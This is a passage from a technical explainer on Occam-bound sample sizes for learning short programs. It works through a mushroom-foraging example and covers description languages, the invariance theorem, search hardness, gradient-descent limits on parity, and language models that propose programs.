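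They also describe a still weaker guarantee, in which the sample size may depend on the distribution too. Even the lookup table meets it when the inputs are countable, since with enough examples the table will contain nearly every input that turns up. The table does not meet the definition of nonuniform learnability, because the same m has to work for a given target under every input distribution.

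A learner doesn't need to know the target's length k in advance. Suppose the forager looks for the shortest consistent rule after 100 mushrooms, then after 200, 400, 800 and so on, and stops when the after-data bound is at most 5%. Each check is another chance to be misled, so she has to divide delta among the checks, for example by giving half to the first, a quarter to the second and an eighth to the third. If the target has 23 bits, the bound is at most 5.7% at the third check and at most 2.9% at the fourth, so she stops at 800 mushrooms at the latest.

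### Programs and their interpreters

So far, a hypothesis has been any rule with a codeword. To let the learner choose among programs, we need a machine that runs them. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* defines an *interpreter* as a Turing machine that takes a program h and an input x, and either outputs a label, 0 or 1, or runs forever. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of instructions.

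The description length of a target f is then the length of the shortest bit string h that makes the interpreter output f(x) for every n-bit input x. If no string does this, the length is infinite. The interpreter can be a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, or a machine that reads h as the wiring diagram of a logic circuit or as the weights of a neural network. The choice of interpreter affects the description length of each target, which the next section covers.

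Every interpreter defines a shortest-description learner. Given m examples, the learner returns a shortest string h for which the interpreter halts on all 2^n inputs and outputs the correct label on every training input. Halting on every input ensures that h also labels inputs the learner hasn't seen.

The paper's Proposition 7 states that there are constants a and b, the same for every interpreter, target and distribution, such that this learner meets the PAC guarantee when

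m ≥ (a/epsilon) × (L + b + ln(1/delta)),

where L is the description length of the target. The proof doesn't use a prefix code. The learner's output never has more than L bits. There are 2^(L+1) - 1 bit strings of up to L bits, and each stands for at most one rule, so they make a finite list. By the union bound, the probability that any bad rule on it survives is below 2^(L+1) × e^(-epsilon × m), and this is at most delta when

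m ≥ ((L + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/delta)) / epsilon.

Since ln 2 is less than 1, the proposition holds with a = 1 and b = 1. For a 23-bit target, the last formula gives 425 examples, compared with 411 for a prefix code.

The proof doesn't need unequal shares, even though there are infinitely many programs, because the target was fixed before the examples arrived. The list of strings up to the target's length was therefore fixed too, even though the learner doesn't know where it ends. However, the proof yields only the before-data form of the bound. A learner that has found a ten-bit program can't put L = 10 into the formula, because the list has to include everything it might have returned, and that depends on the unknown target. The shares 2^(-|h|) wouldn't give an after-data bound on plain bit strings either, because there are 2^k strings of length k, so each length contributes exactly 1 to the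 sum and the total is infinite.

### Programs that never halt

Some programs run forever on some inputs, and no algorithm can tell in every case which ones do. This hardly affects the counting argument, which doesn't involve running programs and only requires that the learner's output come from a list that doesn't depend on the examples. But it makes the learner much harder to build, because a computer that tries programs in order of length will eventually start one that never stops, and it has no general way to distinguish that program from a slow one.

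Running all the programs side by side, a few steps at a time, will eventually turn up one that produces every training label, because the target is among them. But a shorter program that is still running might also fit the labels, so we can never be sure that the program found is the shortest.

A time limit removes the difficulty, because the computer can run each program on all 2^n inputs of n bits, discard any program that exceeds the limit, and be certain of finishing. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* points out that any computable limit makes the learner computable, and suggests 2^(2^(2^n)) steps. For three-bit inputs this is already about 10^77 steps, so a learner with this limit is far from practical.

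The sample size doesn't depend on the step limit. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) shows this for Turing machines with S internal states that run for T steps. Each tape cell holds a 0, a 1 or a blank, so the instruction table has 3S entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry specifies the next state, the bit to write, and whether to move left, move right or stay, so there are 6S possibilities per entry. That makes at most (6S)^(3S) machines, regardless of T. For ten states, epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01, the finite-list theorem gives 2,549 examples.

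The time limit can increase the target's description length. If the shortest program for the target is too slow, the learner must use a longer, faster one, and if no program is fast enough, the problem is no longer realizable. The same paper argues that this loss is harmless when the limit is generous, because a rule that takes unbounded time to evaluate is useless for prediction.

When there are infinitely many possible inputs, the learner can't check a program on all of them, even with a time limit. It can only run the program on the training inputs, and the program may still time out on a new one. Chan and Cotterell let such a program return a special error output, so that every program has an output for every input. The error output never matches the correct label, so a failure counts as a mistake. The same proof then bounds the probability that the program gives either the wrong label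 or no label.

Another idea is to use a language that contains only programs that always halt. Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, recalls why no computer can list exactly these programs. If it could, we could write a program that takes a number i, runs the i-th program on the list on input i, and outputs the opposite label. This program always halts, but it disagrees with every program on the list. Any such language therefore leaves out some rules that a computer could evaluate.

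Sterkenburg also describes a class, introduced by Agarwal and others in 2020, for which the sample-size guarantee holds but no computer can do the learning if it must return a rule from the class. The inputs are whole numbers. Rule h_i gives the label 1 to the number 2i, and also to 2i + 1 if the i-th program halts on input i. Every other number gets the label 0. Each rule is easy to compute, since it gives the label 1 to at most two numbers. Suppose a computer could learn the class under this restriction. We could give it many copies of a single example, the number 2i with the label 1. Only h_i fits, so the computer would have to return h_i, and we could run h_i on 2i + 1 to find out whether the i-th program halts. No computer can do this for every i. A computer can learn the class if it may return any rule that gives the label 1 to at most two numbers, whether or not that rule belongs to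 the class.

### A program of sixty characters

The forager could write her rule as a line of Python:

`def f(x): return x.gills and x.wood and not x.smells_almonds`

This has 60 characters. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, give a bound for programs written in characters instead of bits. Their learner tries all strings of one character, then all strings of two, and so on. It rejects a string if it doesn't compile, exceeds the time limit or gets a training label wrong, and returns the first one that passes. If some program of L characters computes the target, then with probability at least 1 - delta the error is at most

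(L ln|alphabet| + ln(2L^2/delta)) / m,

where |alphabet| is the number of different characters.

The proof divides delta among the program lengths. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... equals π²/6, so if length L gets 6 × delta/(π² × L^2), the shares add up to delta. For each length L, the finite-list theorem applies to a list of at most |alphabet|^L programs. The constant π²/6 is about 1.64, and Singhal and colleagues round it up to 2.

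ASCII, the basic character set for English text and program code, has 128 characters, and ln 128 is 4.852. For L = 60, the first term is 291.1. With delta = 0.01, the second is ln 720,000, or 13.5. The sum is 304.6, and dividing by epsilon = 0.05 gives 6,093 examples. There are about 10^126 strings of 60 characters, too many for any computer to search, but they add only 291.1 to the numerator.

The arguments in this section lead to slightly different numbers for the same program, which takes 420 bits at seven bits per character:

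| How the proof treats the length | Examples | After-data form |
|---|---|---|
| The learner knows that the program has 60 characters | 5,915 | not needed |
| Count all strings of up to 420 bits | 5,929 | no |
| Prefix code, with an extra character to mark the end | 6,012 | yes |
| Divide delta among the lengths | 6,093 | yes |

Not knowing the length therefore requires at most 3% more examples. An end marker is the usual way to turn a programming language into a prefix code, and Shalev-Shwartz mentions it in his slides. The marker adds a fixed 4.85 to the numerator, while dividing delta among the lengths adds ln(2L^2), which is larger for any program of more than eight characters.

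Singhal and colleagues also compute the guaranteed accuracy for a target that depends on whether the number of ones among ten chosen bits is odd. They set delta to one in ten billion. With 1,000 examples the guarantee is 46.7%, which is worse than tossing a coin, and with 10,000 it is 94.7%. Requiring such high confidence adds little to the error bound, since ln(1/delta) contributes only 23 to a numerator of about 533, and nearly all the rest comes from the length of the program.

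The forager also needs more examples when her rule is written as a longer program. Her Python program requires almost fifteen times as many mushrooms as the 23-bit version of the same rule.

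## How the choice of language changes the sample size

The almost fifteenfold difference between the forager's two versions of her rule comes entirely from the language. The guarantee would be of little use if switching to another reasonable language could change it without limit. For languages that can express every program, a theorem from the 1960s limits the change.

### The invariance theorem

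A universal language is one whose interpreter can run any program. The length of the shortest program for an object on a fixed universal machine is the object's *Kolmogorov complexity*. Here the objects are rules. Take a universal language U and any other language V. By the *invariance theorem*, there is a constant K such that, for every rule h,

length of h in U ≤ length of h in V + K.

To prove this, we write an interpreter for V in U and put it in front of the shortest V-description of h. The result is a U-program for h, so the shortest U-program for h is at most K longer than the shortest V-description, where K is the length of the interpreter. K is the same for every rule. If V is universal too, the argument also works in the other direction, so the two shortest lengths never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information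 Theory*, applies this to LISP and Python.

A translator for the forager's language of conditions fits on one line of Python:

`def f(x,b): return all(x[int(b[i:i+5],2)]==int(b[i+5]) for i in range(5,5+6*int(b[:5],2),6))`

Here x holds the twenty answers as zeros and ones, and b starts with the rule's codeword. The translator has 93 characters, or 651 bits, including a line break to mark its end. We also need a machine that accepts a program followed by raw bits. *From Philosophy to Program Size* describes one that reads a LISP expression followed by binary data, and the same arrangement works for Python.

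Writing the three-condition rule directly in Python takes 427 bits, including an end marker, compared with 674 bits for the translator and codeword. For a rule with all twenty conditions, the translator and codeword take 776 bits, while writing the rule out at the same rate per condition would take more than 2,300. The translator's length is therefore an upper bound on the difference in description length, and the actual difference is smaller for some rules.

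The theorem also requires U to accept such attached data at its normal length. Bédard gives the example of a universal machine that reads the attached data in unary, as a row of ones. The theorem fails for this machine, where a 23-bit codeword would become a row of at least 8.4 million ones.

### When the translator is longer than the rule

In the theory of long strings, a fixed constant hardly matters. A 2,000-bit translator adds 2% to a program of 100,000 bits and about 2% to the 1.39 million examples that the formula requires for it. For a short rule, the same translator accounts for most of the examples required. Each extra bit adds ln 2/epsilon examples, which is 13.9 at epsilon = 0.05, so 2,000 bits add about 27,700 and raise the forager's sample from 411 mushrooms to 28,137.

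*LT^2C^2* (2013) calls this dependence on the machine "a fundamental problem" for short sequences. Kolmogorov hoped that the dependence would be moderate in practice. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that he supposed reasonable universal languages would agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Even a disagreement of 300 bits would matter to a learner, because it would add 4,159 examples, and a disagreement of 20,000 bits would add 277,000.

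The theorem doesn't require the language to be reasonable. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to modify an existing language so that any chosen object has a very short program. The forager could let the single bit 0 stand for "gills, wood and no almonds" and write every other rule as a 1 followed by its Python program, which still gives a prefix code. Her rule is now one bit long and needs 106 mushrooms, and every other rule needs only 14 more mushrooms than before.

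This language is valid if she fixed it before she saw the basket, but the short codeword helps only if her guess about the target is right. The Kraft inequality prevents her from giving every rule a short codeword. The invariance theorem still allows a language tailored to any single rule, so the theorem alone doesn't make shortness objective.

### What a more general language costs

Python can express the forager's conjunctions, but also countless rules that have nothing to do with whether a mushroom is edible. Yang and colleagues show that these extra rules do little harm as long as the useful ones stay short.

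They say that a general language B *dominates* a special language A with factor C if every rule that A can describe is at most C times as long in B. Suppose two shortest-description learners see the same examples, one using A and the other using B. The first returns some consistent rule of k bits. That rule has at most C × k bits in B, and it fits the data, so the second learner returns something no longer than C × k bits. If the target has k bits in A, the B-learner's requirement is therefore at most

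(C × k ln 2 + ln(1/delta)) / epsilon.

The factor C doesn't affect the confidence term, so the required sample size grows by a factor of a little less than C. With C = 2, the forager needs 730 mushrooms instead of 411.

The simplest case is a finite list of rules. Yang and colleagues consider replacing an expert's list with one a million times longer that includes it. Specifying a rule then takes log2(1,000,000), or about 20, more bits. The forager's 3.5 billion conjunctions would become 3.5 million billion rules, and she would need 808 mushrooms instead of 532.

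A single factor for all rules exaggerates the loss for long rules, because it has to cover the worst case. The translator above makes a twenty-condition rule at most 6.2 times as long in Python as in the language of conditions, but the three-condition rule is 18.6 times as long when written out. A fixed factor is more suitable when the overhead grows with the rule, as it often does in neural networks.

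Yang and colleagues apply the Occam bound to two kinds of language model. A recursive model solves each subtask in a separate context containing only that subtask, whereas a standard model reads everything written so far. They prove that a standard model can reconstruct the separate context and then apply the same rule, using a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. The guarantee for the standard model is therefore worse by at most about a constant factor. Consistent with this, the recursive model in their experiments reached high accuracy with fewer examples, and the standard model caught up when it had enough data. The comparison covers only inputs from the training distribution, and the two learners may well choose rules that disagree on other inputs.

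No such limit applies when a learner moves from a general language to a special one. For example, the language of conditions has no codeword for "edible if the number of yes answers is odd", which can be written in Python in a few characters. A learner that uses the wrong special language may therefore never find a good rule, however many examples it has.

### Shortest programs and shortest circuits

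Two languages can often both describe every rule on n-bit inputs, but one needs far more bits for some rules. In *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*, Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne compare a learner that returns a shortest Turing-machine program with one that returns a shortest Boolean circuit. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free diagram of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of inputs. Each gate acts once, so a circuit can't repeat a step, whereas a program can run the same few instructions over an input of any length.

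The results for circuits also hold for simple neural networks of finite precision, because each can simulate the other with a description at most a constant factor longer. But they don't cover networks that reuse weights, such as convolutional and recurrent networks.

Pinon and colleagues measure the advantage of programs in two ways. The *true gain* on a learning problem is the number of examples the circuit learner needs, divided by the number the program learner needs. The *provable gain* replaces the second number with the number that the Occam bound guarantees is enough. If the circuit learner needs 10,000 examples and the program learner needs 500, but the bound guarantees success only from 2,000, the true gain is 20 and the provable gain is 5. The provable gain is never larger than the true gain, so an upper limit on the provable gain doesn't limit the true gain. Both gains are calculated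 for the target and input distribution that make them largest, among targets whose programs have at most n^d bits for some fixed d.

| Comparison | Measure | Result for n-bit inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits over programs | provable gain | at most a constant |
| Programs with practically unlimited time over circuits | true gain | at least of order 2^n/n |
| Programs limited to about n^c steps over circuits | true gain | at least of order n^(1 - gamma), for every gamma > 0 |
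| Programs limited to about n^c steps over circuits | provable gain | at most of order n^c × (log n)^2 |

The first row follows from the invariance theorem, since a program can contain an interpreter for circuits. The constant can be large, and is 2,001 with a 2,000-bit interpreter and the values from the previous section.

To get the exponential gain in the second row, Pinon and colleagues construct a target that is as hard as possible for circuits. A fixed program goes through all labellings of the n-bit inputs in order and finds the shortest circuit that matches each one with error at most epsilon. It stops at the first labelling for which this circuit is extremely long, which means over 748,000 bits for twenty questions (n = 20) and epsilon = 0.05. Such a labelling must exist, because shorter circuits can approximate at most half of all labellings. The program is the same for every n,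 so a learner that uses programs needs a number of examples that doesn't grow with n.

The circuit learner needs many more examples, because with fewer it returns a circuit too small to approximate the target. For any m examples, there is a decision tree with at most m leaves that labels them all correctly, and a circuit can imitate the tree with a number of gates proportional to m. The learner therefore returns a circuit of at most roughly that size, which can't be large enough until m is of order 2^n/n.

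The target is computable in principle, but nobody will meet it in practice. For twenty questions, the program has to go through 2^1,048,576 labellings and search an enormous number of circuits for each. Pinon and colleagues therefore also study programs that must finish in about n^c steps, for some fixed power c.

A much simpler target, the *parity* rule, shows an advantage here. It gives the label 1 if an odd number of the n input bits are 1. In Python it is `def f(x): return sum(x)%2`, which has 25 characters for every n. A circuit for parity must have at least n nodes, because it has to read every input bit. If it leaves one out, flipping that bit changes the correct label but not the circuit's output, so the circuit is wrong exactly half the time on uniformly distributed inputs. When m is small compared with n, the circuit learner returns a circuit that is too small to read every bit.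 The number of examples it needs therefore grows almost in proportion to n, while the number the program learner needs stays constant.

The last row of the table gives a limit on the gain the Occam bound can prove. A circuit can imitate t steps of a Turing machine with about t × log t gates for each instruction in the machine. If a program runs for n^c steps, the circuit's description is therefore at most about n^c × (log n)^2 times as long as the program, and by the domination argument the guaranteed sample size grows by at most about the same factor. For programs that run in quadratic time, the proven gain is nearly linear in n, well below the limit, which is slightly above n^2.

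### Why the gap is hard to close

Pinon and colleagues show that several possible answers to whether the gain grows faster than n, for example like n^1.1, would have large consequences for the theory of computation. Their results involve two classes of yes/no problems, P and NP. P contains those that a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the input length, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. Whether P equals NP was a famous open question when they wrote in 2022.

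Suppose first that someone proved a superlinear gain, meaning that some rules have short, fast programs but need circuits that are longer by a factor greater than, say, n^1.1. Consider the task of taking a program and an input and running the program for a limited number of steps. This task is in P. We could turn a circuit for it into a circuit for any of those rules by fixing the program part of its input, so the task's circuits would also have to grow faster than linearly. As of 2022, nobody had proved such a lower bound even for a problem in NP, although most problems there look much harder than this one.

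A proof that the *true* gain never grows faster than linearly, apart from factors smaller than any power of n, would imply that P and NP are different. If they were equal, P would contain problems that circuits with n^2 gates can't approximate. For such a problem, the circuit learner would need at least about n^2 examples and the program learner only a constant number, so the true gain would be at least quadratic.

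The two results use different measures, so neither conclusion follows if the true gain is superlinear but the provable gain is not. Pinon and colleagues also show that the true gain is superlinear if some problem solvable in exponential time needs circuits of exponential size, an assumption used in research on removing randomness from algorithms. They apply such a problem to a number of input bits proportional to log n. A program can then solve it in polynomial time, but we can still make the required circuit size grow at least as fast as any chosen power of n.

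### A language model as a description language

So far, people have designed the languages by hand, but a language model can also serve as one. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the preceding text. The probability of a whole program is the product of its tokens' probabilities and the probability that the text ends there. Chan and Cotterell use these program probabilities as a prior, so a program with probability p has a code length of log2(1/p) bits.

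The saving can be large for the forager's line of Python. The line has 19 tokens when split into words and punctuation marks, plus one to mark the end. If the model gives each of these 20 tokens a probability of 1/4, each takes two bits, and the whole line takes 40.

| Language for the three-condition rule | Bits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| List of conditions | 23 | 411 |
| Language model, two bits per token | 40 | 647 |
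| Fixed vocabulary of 128 tokens | 140 | 2,033 |
| Python in ASCII characters | 427 | 6,012 |

Singhal and colleagues report a similar effect from changing only the tokens used to write a program. They calculated the Occam bound on the error of a program that tests whether a number is prime, given 100,000 examples. The bound was 0.8% with the program written in ASCII and 0.3% with a vocabulary of 64 Python tokens.

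A model helps more when its probabilities better match the targets that come up. Bédard shows that when objects have known probabilities p, codeword lengths of log2(1/p) give the shortest average. In his example, eight horses win races with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. Codewords of these lengths average two bits per winner, while equal-length codewords take three. If the horses were candidate rules, the shorter descriptions would reduce the sample size by 14 examples on average.

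A model gives probabilities to strings, though, and many strings can compute the same rule. Reordering the forager's conditions, for example, changes the text but not the label of any mushroom. Chan and Cotterell therefore distinguish a program's text from the function it computes. The weight of a function is the total probability of all the texts that compute it. If a thousand texts for the target each have probability one in a billion, the target's weight is one in a million, and the number of examples required drops from 507 to 369. Using the probability of a single text still gives a valid bound, but a weaker one.

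Like any other prior, the model must not depend on the examples counted in the bound. Suppose the forager puts her 500 labelled mushrooms in the model's prompt, and the model responds with a lookup table to which it gives a probability near 1. The formula would then give an error bound of ln(100)/500, or 0.9%, for a table that may be useless on new mushrooms. Fine-tuning the model on the basket would cause the same problem. The prompt or training data can include a mushroom guide that contains the true rule, which gives that rule a high weight, because her basket is still a fresh random sample.

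She can also use some of her mushrooms to choose the prior and count only the rest toward the bound. Chan and Cotterell do this by putting a few seed examples in the prompt and drawing a separate sample for the bound. Singhal and colleagues gave the model 100 labelled examples, let it propose up to five programs, and chose among them with another 100. The second 100 played no part in the proposals, so the bound can treat the programs as a fixed list of at most five rules. If one of them fits all of the second 100, the finite-list theorem bounds its error by (ln 5 + ln 100)/100, or 6.2%, with 99% confidence, whatever the program's length.

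A poor model can weaken the bound but can't make it false. Chan and Cotterell tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 1,114 Python functions. They grouped programs that gave the same outputs on the sample, and found that the group with the highest probability under the model contained the target much less often than that probability implied. An overconfident model assigns little probability to the other programs, so if the target is one of them, it gets a long codeword.

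The invariance theorem gives only a weak guarantee here, because a translator from the model's code to plain Python would have to include the model itself. For 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that is 112 billion bits, or about 1.6 trillion examples at epsilon = 0.05. The forager can get a much better guarantee by combining the two languages, using the first bit of each codeword to indicate whether the rest is in the model's code or in ordinary Python. Every rule is then at most one bit longer than the shorter of its two descriptions, so if the model is badly wrong about her forest, she needs only 14 more mushrooms than if she had used Python from the start.

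## The cost of finding a short program

The sample sizes so far assume that the learner can find a short rule that fits, however long the search takes. The search is quick in the forager's language of conditions, because at most 8.4 million codewords have 23 bits or fewer and a laptop can test them all in seconds. Finding her 60-character line of Python this way would take far longer.

### Trying every program in order of length

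The simplest search tries strings in order of length until one compiles and fits the data. Singhal and colleagues point out that the 128 ASCII characters give 128^10, or about 1.2 × 10^21, strings of ten characters. A computer that tested a billion strings per second would need about 37,000 years to test them all. Each additional character multiplies the search time by 128 but adds only 97 examples to the sample size at epsilon = 0.05.

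A good prior shortens the search as well as the description. If the target has weight p, at most 1/p programs have weight p or more, because the weights sum to at most 1. A learner that tries programs in order of decreasing weight therefore reaches the target within 1/p attempts. So the search grows with 1/p, while the sample size grows only with ln(1/p). With the language model that describes the forager's program in 40 bits, the search ends within 2^40 programs, or about 1.1 trillion. At a billion programs per second, this takes up to 18 minutes, ignoring the considerable work of listing programs in the right order. HySynth, a 2024 system that Chan and Cotterell discuss, takes a similar approach. It samples programs from a language model, turns them into a probabilistic grammar, and uses the grammar to guide an enumeration.

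### Universal search

Enumeration needs a time limit, since some programs never halt and others are very slow. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that works without a limit set in advance. In phase i of the search, the computer runs each program of length l ≤ i for up to 2^(i - l) steps, so each extra bit halves a program's time. With a prefix code, the Kraft inequality limits phase i to 2^i steps in total.

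Suppose the target program has k bits and needs t steps to label all the training examples. The search gives it that many steps by phase k + log2(t), rounded up. Each phase has twice the budget of the previous one, so the whole search takes at most 4 × 2^k × t steps. Neither k nor t has to be specified in advance.

The search may return a program that is longer than the target but faster. Labelling m examples takes at least m steps, so if the target takes at most s steps per example, the returned program is less than log2(s) + 1 bits longer than the target. For a 23-bit target that takes 1,000 steps per mushroom, the returned program can have up to 33 bits, which raises the required sample from 411 mushrooms to 550. The search then takes up to 1.8 × 10^13 steps, or about five hours at a billion steps per second. For the Python program, which takes 427 bits with its end marker, the factor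 2^427 makes the search infeasible.

Levin's search can also run learning methods as programs and check the rules they produce. It is then slower than the best such method by at most a constant factor, but that constant is about 2^1000 if the method takes 1,000 bits to write down.

The quantity that controls this search, a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, defines a variant of Kolmogorov complexity called Kt. Kt can be computed in exponential time, and Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira note in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) that nobody has proved it can't be computed in polynomial time. However, *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) proves that a related measure, which lets programs use random bits, is hard to compute even for randomized algorithms.

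### Why a general shortcut is unlikely

Ko (1991) studied a time-limited version of the search for the shortest program. Given labelled examples, a time limit and a number s, the computer must decide whether some program of at most s bits produces all the labels in time. Ko showed that a large family of standard proof techniques could not establish that this task is NP-hard, but Hirahara (2022) found a proof outside that family in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. A method that solved the task quickly, without trying so many programs, would therefore give fast randomized methods for every problem in NP.

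The problem remains hard even when an approximate answer is enough. Hirahara's proof applies to distinguishing two cases. In the first, a fast program of s bits gets every label right. In the second, even programs longer than s bits by a factor that grows with the number of input bits do barely better than random guessing.

In the first situation, the labels follow a parity rule, which gives the label 1 if an odd number of certain chosen input bits are 1. Each example gives a linear equation about which bits count, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, easily finds a parity rule that satisfies them all. This rule takes n bits to write down, one for each input bit. It is hard to find out whether the rule has a much shorter description. With 1,000 input bits, the Occam bound for Gaussian elimination is 13,956 examples at epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01.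 For a learner that could find a 100-bit description of the rule, the bound would be 1,479.

The hardness proof relies on gaps in the data. Hirahara proved NP-hardness for lists of labels with some left blank, and a basket of 532 mushrooms leaves more than a million of the 1,048,576 possible mushrooms unlabeled. If the forager had labels for all of them in a fixed order, the task would be to find a short, fast program that prints the whole list. Goldberg and colleagues report that nobody knows whether this task is NP-hard.

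A learner can sometimes avoid a hard search by using a different kind of hypothesis. Suppose a mushroom is edible if it satisfies at least one of three conjunctions. Hirahara recalls a 1988 result by Pitt and Valiant that learning such rules is NP-hard if the hypothesis must have the same form. But we can rewrite the rule as a long list of requirements, each of which takes one condition from each conjunction and joins them with "or". Twenty questions allow 9,920 different requirements. The forager starts with all of them and strikes out every one that an edible mushroom violates, as in the elimination method. This is fast, but the list of possible hypotheses is much longer. The finite-list theorem therefore requires 137,613 examples for the fast method, almost a hundred times the 1,411 it requires for a learner that finds three consistent conjunctions.

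For some rules, changing the form of the hypothesis doesn't help. If a cipher has a 128-bit key and the label is the first bit of the encrypted input, there are 2^128 possible rules, so 1,867 examples are enough to ensure that any key that fits them has an error of at most 5%. But if the cipher is secure, no fast learner can predict the labels much better than chance, whatever kind of hypothesis it uses. Valiant drew this conclusion in 1984. The argument assumes that secure ciphers exist, or equivalently that *one-way functions* do, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

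Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, connect these two kinds of hardness. They study the problem of estimating the length of the shortest program that gets all but a few labels right. Their results depend on a number *a* that measures how much extra advice a procedure needs to generate the examples. Estimating the length to within a factor slightly smaller than *a* is NP-hard. If the factor is a sufficiently large multiple of *a*, the problem is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist.

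All this concerns methods that must work for every short program, but Goldberg and colleagues give a useful class for which a fast method exists. A *linear threshold rule* adds up a weight for each yes and compares the total with a cut-off. Linear programming can quickly find weights that fit the examples. There are at most about 2^(n^2) such rules on n yes/no questions. For twenty questions, this corresponds to 400 bits, or 5,638 examples.

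### What gradient training can see

Most machine learning today doesn't search over programs. *Stochastic gradient descent* adjusts the parameters of a neural network in many small steps, and each step moves down the average slope of the error over a small batch of examples. Each step takes little computation. But nothing ensures that the trained network has a short description, so the guarantee for the shortest-description learner doesn't apply, even if the network fits every training example.

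Parity shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the label is the parity of ten out of 100 input bits, and the learner doesn't know which ten. There are N = 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose them, so ln N is 30.5. By the finite-list theorem, 141 examples are enough for an error of at most 25% with 99% confidence, because (30.5 + ln 100)/0.25 is about 140.4.

A learner that sees the examples only through averages is in a much worse position. Two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess with nine of the ten bits right predicts no better than a coin toss. In a *statistical query*, the learner asks for the average of any function of the input and label with values between -1 and 1. The answer under each rule may differ from the answer that random labels would give, but because the rules are uncorrelated, the squares of these differences sum to at most 1 over all the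 rules. At most 10,000 of the 17 trillion rules can therefore change the answer by 0.01 or more, and all the others give almost the same answer as random labels.

An average over t examples has a random error of about 1/√t, so one query can single out about t rules, and the learner needs about N/t queries to cover them all. Singhal and colleagues apply this to a form of gradient descent that updates one parameter at a time and reads each example's slope to b bits of precision. With q fresh examples, it can do no more than a learner with about q × 2^b queries, each about as accurate as an average over q × 2^b examples. To cover all the rules, (q × 2^b)^2 must be at least of order N. The number of fresh examples is therefore at least of order

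√N / 2^b

for any such procedure that reaches an error of 25% or less on every one of these parities with probability at least 5/6.

Here √N is 4.2 million. With 8-bit slopes, the lower bound is of order 16,000 examples, compared with 141 for the finite-list theorem. With 16-bit slopes, it drops to about 63, too few to be an obstacle. A sufficiently precise slope can encode an entire example, and a learner that can read whole examples could use Gaussian elimination. The lower bound becomes large again when the parity involves more bits. For 50 unknown bits among 100, it is of order 4.8 billion examples even with 16-bit slopes, while the finite-list theorem requires 286.

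To test gradient training, Singhal and colleagues trained BLOOM-75M, a small language-model architecture, from scratch on 100,000 examples of each of three tasks. In the second task, the label is the parity of the bits after a fixed local rule has updated each one according to its neighbours. The last column shows the accuracy that the Occam bound guarantees for a learner that returns a shortest Python program.

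| Task, with inputs of length 100 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Guarantee for a shortest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 10 unknown bits | 99.8% | 50.7% | 99.5% |
| Parity after a local update | 99.9% | 50.4% | 98.5% |
| Is the number prime? | 100% | 59.9% | 99.2% |

The network fitted its training examples almost perfectly but learned almost nothing about the two parity rules. Its accuracy on the ten-bit parity was 49.9% with ten examples and hardly rose from there. On the second task, it reached 99.9% with 20 input bits but only 50.3% with 25.

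The lower bound doesn't fully explain these failures. It assumes fresh examples at every step, whereas the network went through the same examples 1,000 times. At ordinary precision, the bound is also too small to matter for ten bits. The experiment used a single learning rate, but Singhal and colleagues tried a wide range of learning rates and batch sizes on a larger network, Qwen3-1.7B, with 200 examples. Its best accuracy on the ten-bit parity was 51.1%.

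### Programs proposed by a language model

Singhal and colleagues avoid most of the search by having a language model propose up to five programs. The model makes each proposal independently, given 100 labelled examples and a request for a concise Python function that produces the labels. The method then discards duplicates and programs that fail to run, tests the rest on 100 held-out examples, and returns the one with the fewest errors. The model never sees the test results.

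The next table gives test accuracies for inputs of length 100. The first column of results shows the best of three networks trained from scratch on the same 200 examples. The other three columns use GPT-5-Thinking, a model from 2025. In the second column, it saw all 200 examples and predicted the labels of new inputs itself. In the third it wrote programs without being able to run code, and in the fourth it wrote programs and could run code.

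| Task | Trained network | Model predicts labels | Model writes programs, no tools | Model writes programs, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 52.2% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity of 10 unknown bits | 51.3% | 79.0% | 50.4% | 100% |
| Parity after a local update | 50.2% | 46.0% | 50.2% | 100% |
| Palindromes | 51.6% | 91.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets of two types | 51.5% | 59.0% | 79.9% | 100% |
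| Is x prime? | 58.8% | 62.0% | 52.9% | 100% |
| Is x + 47 prime? | 56.0% | 56.0% | 64.0% | 80.6% |
| Parity of the SHA-256 hash | 51.0% | 46.0% | 50.2% | 50.1% |

With tools, the program-writing model reached 100% on ten of the thirteen tasks in the full comparison. Much of the search evidently happens within each proposal, where the model can write code, run it on the examples and try again. In one recorded run on the ten-bit parity, the model set up the labels as a system of linear equations and solved it. In another, on primality, it tried rules about the digits, then remainders, and ended with a standard primality test.

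These targets favour the method, because most of them are well-known algorithms that a language model is likely to propose. Adding 47 to the number before testing it lowered the accuracy from 100% to 80.6%. Singhal and colleagues also tried a mushroom-classification dataset, which they rescaled so that the model couldn't recognise it. The method reached 72.2% and a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 70.8%, but the difference is within the margin of error.

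As before, the proposals count as a fixed list of at most five rules, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the program's length. If the chosen program makes no mistakes on the 100 held-out examples, its error is at most (ln 5 + ln 20)/100, or 4.6%, with 95% confidence. The length-based bound for a 60-character program and 100 examples would be about 300%.

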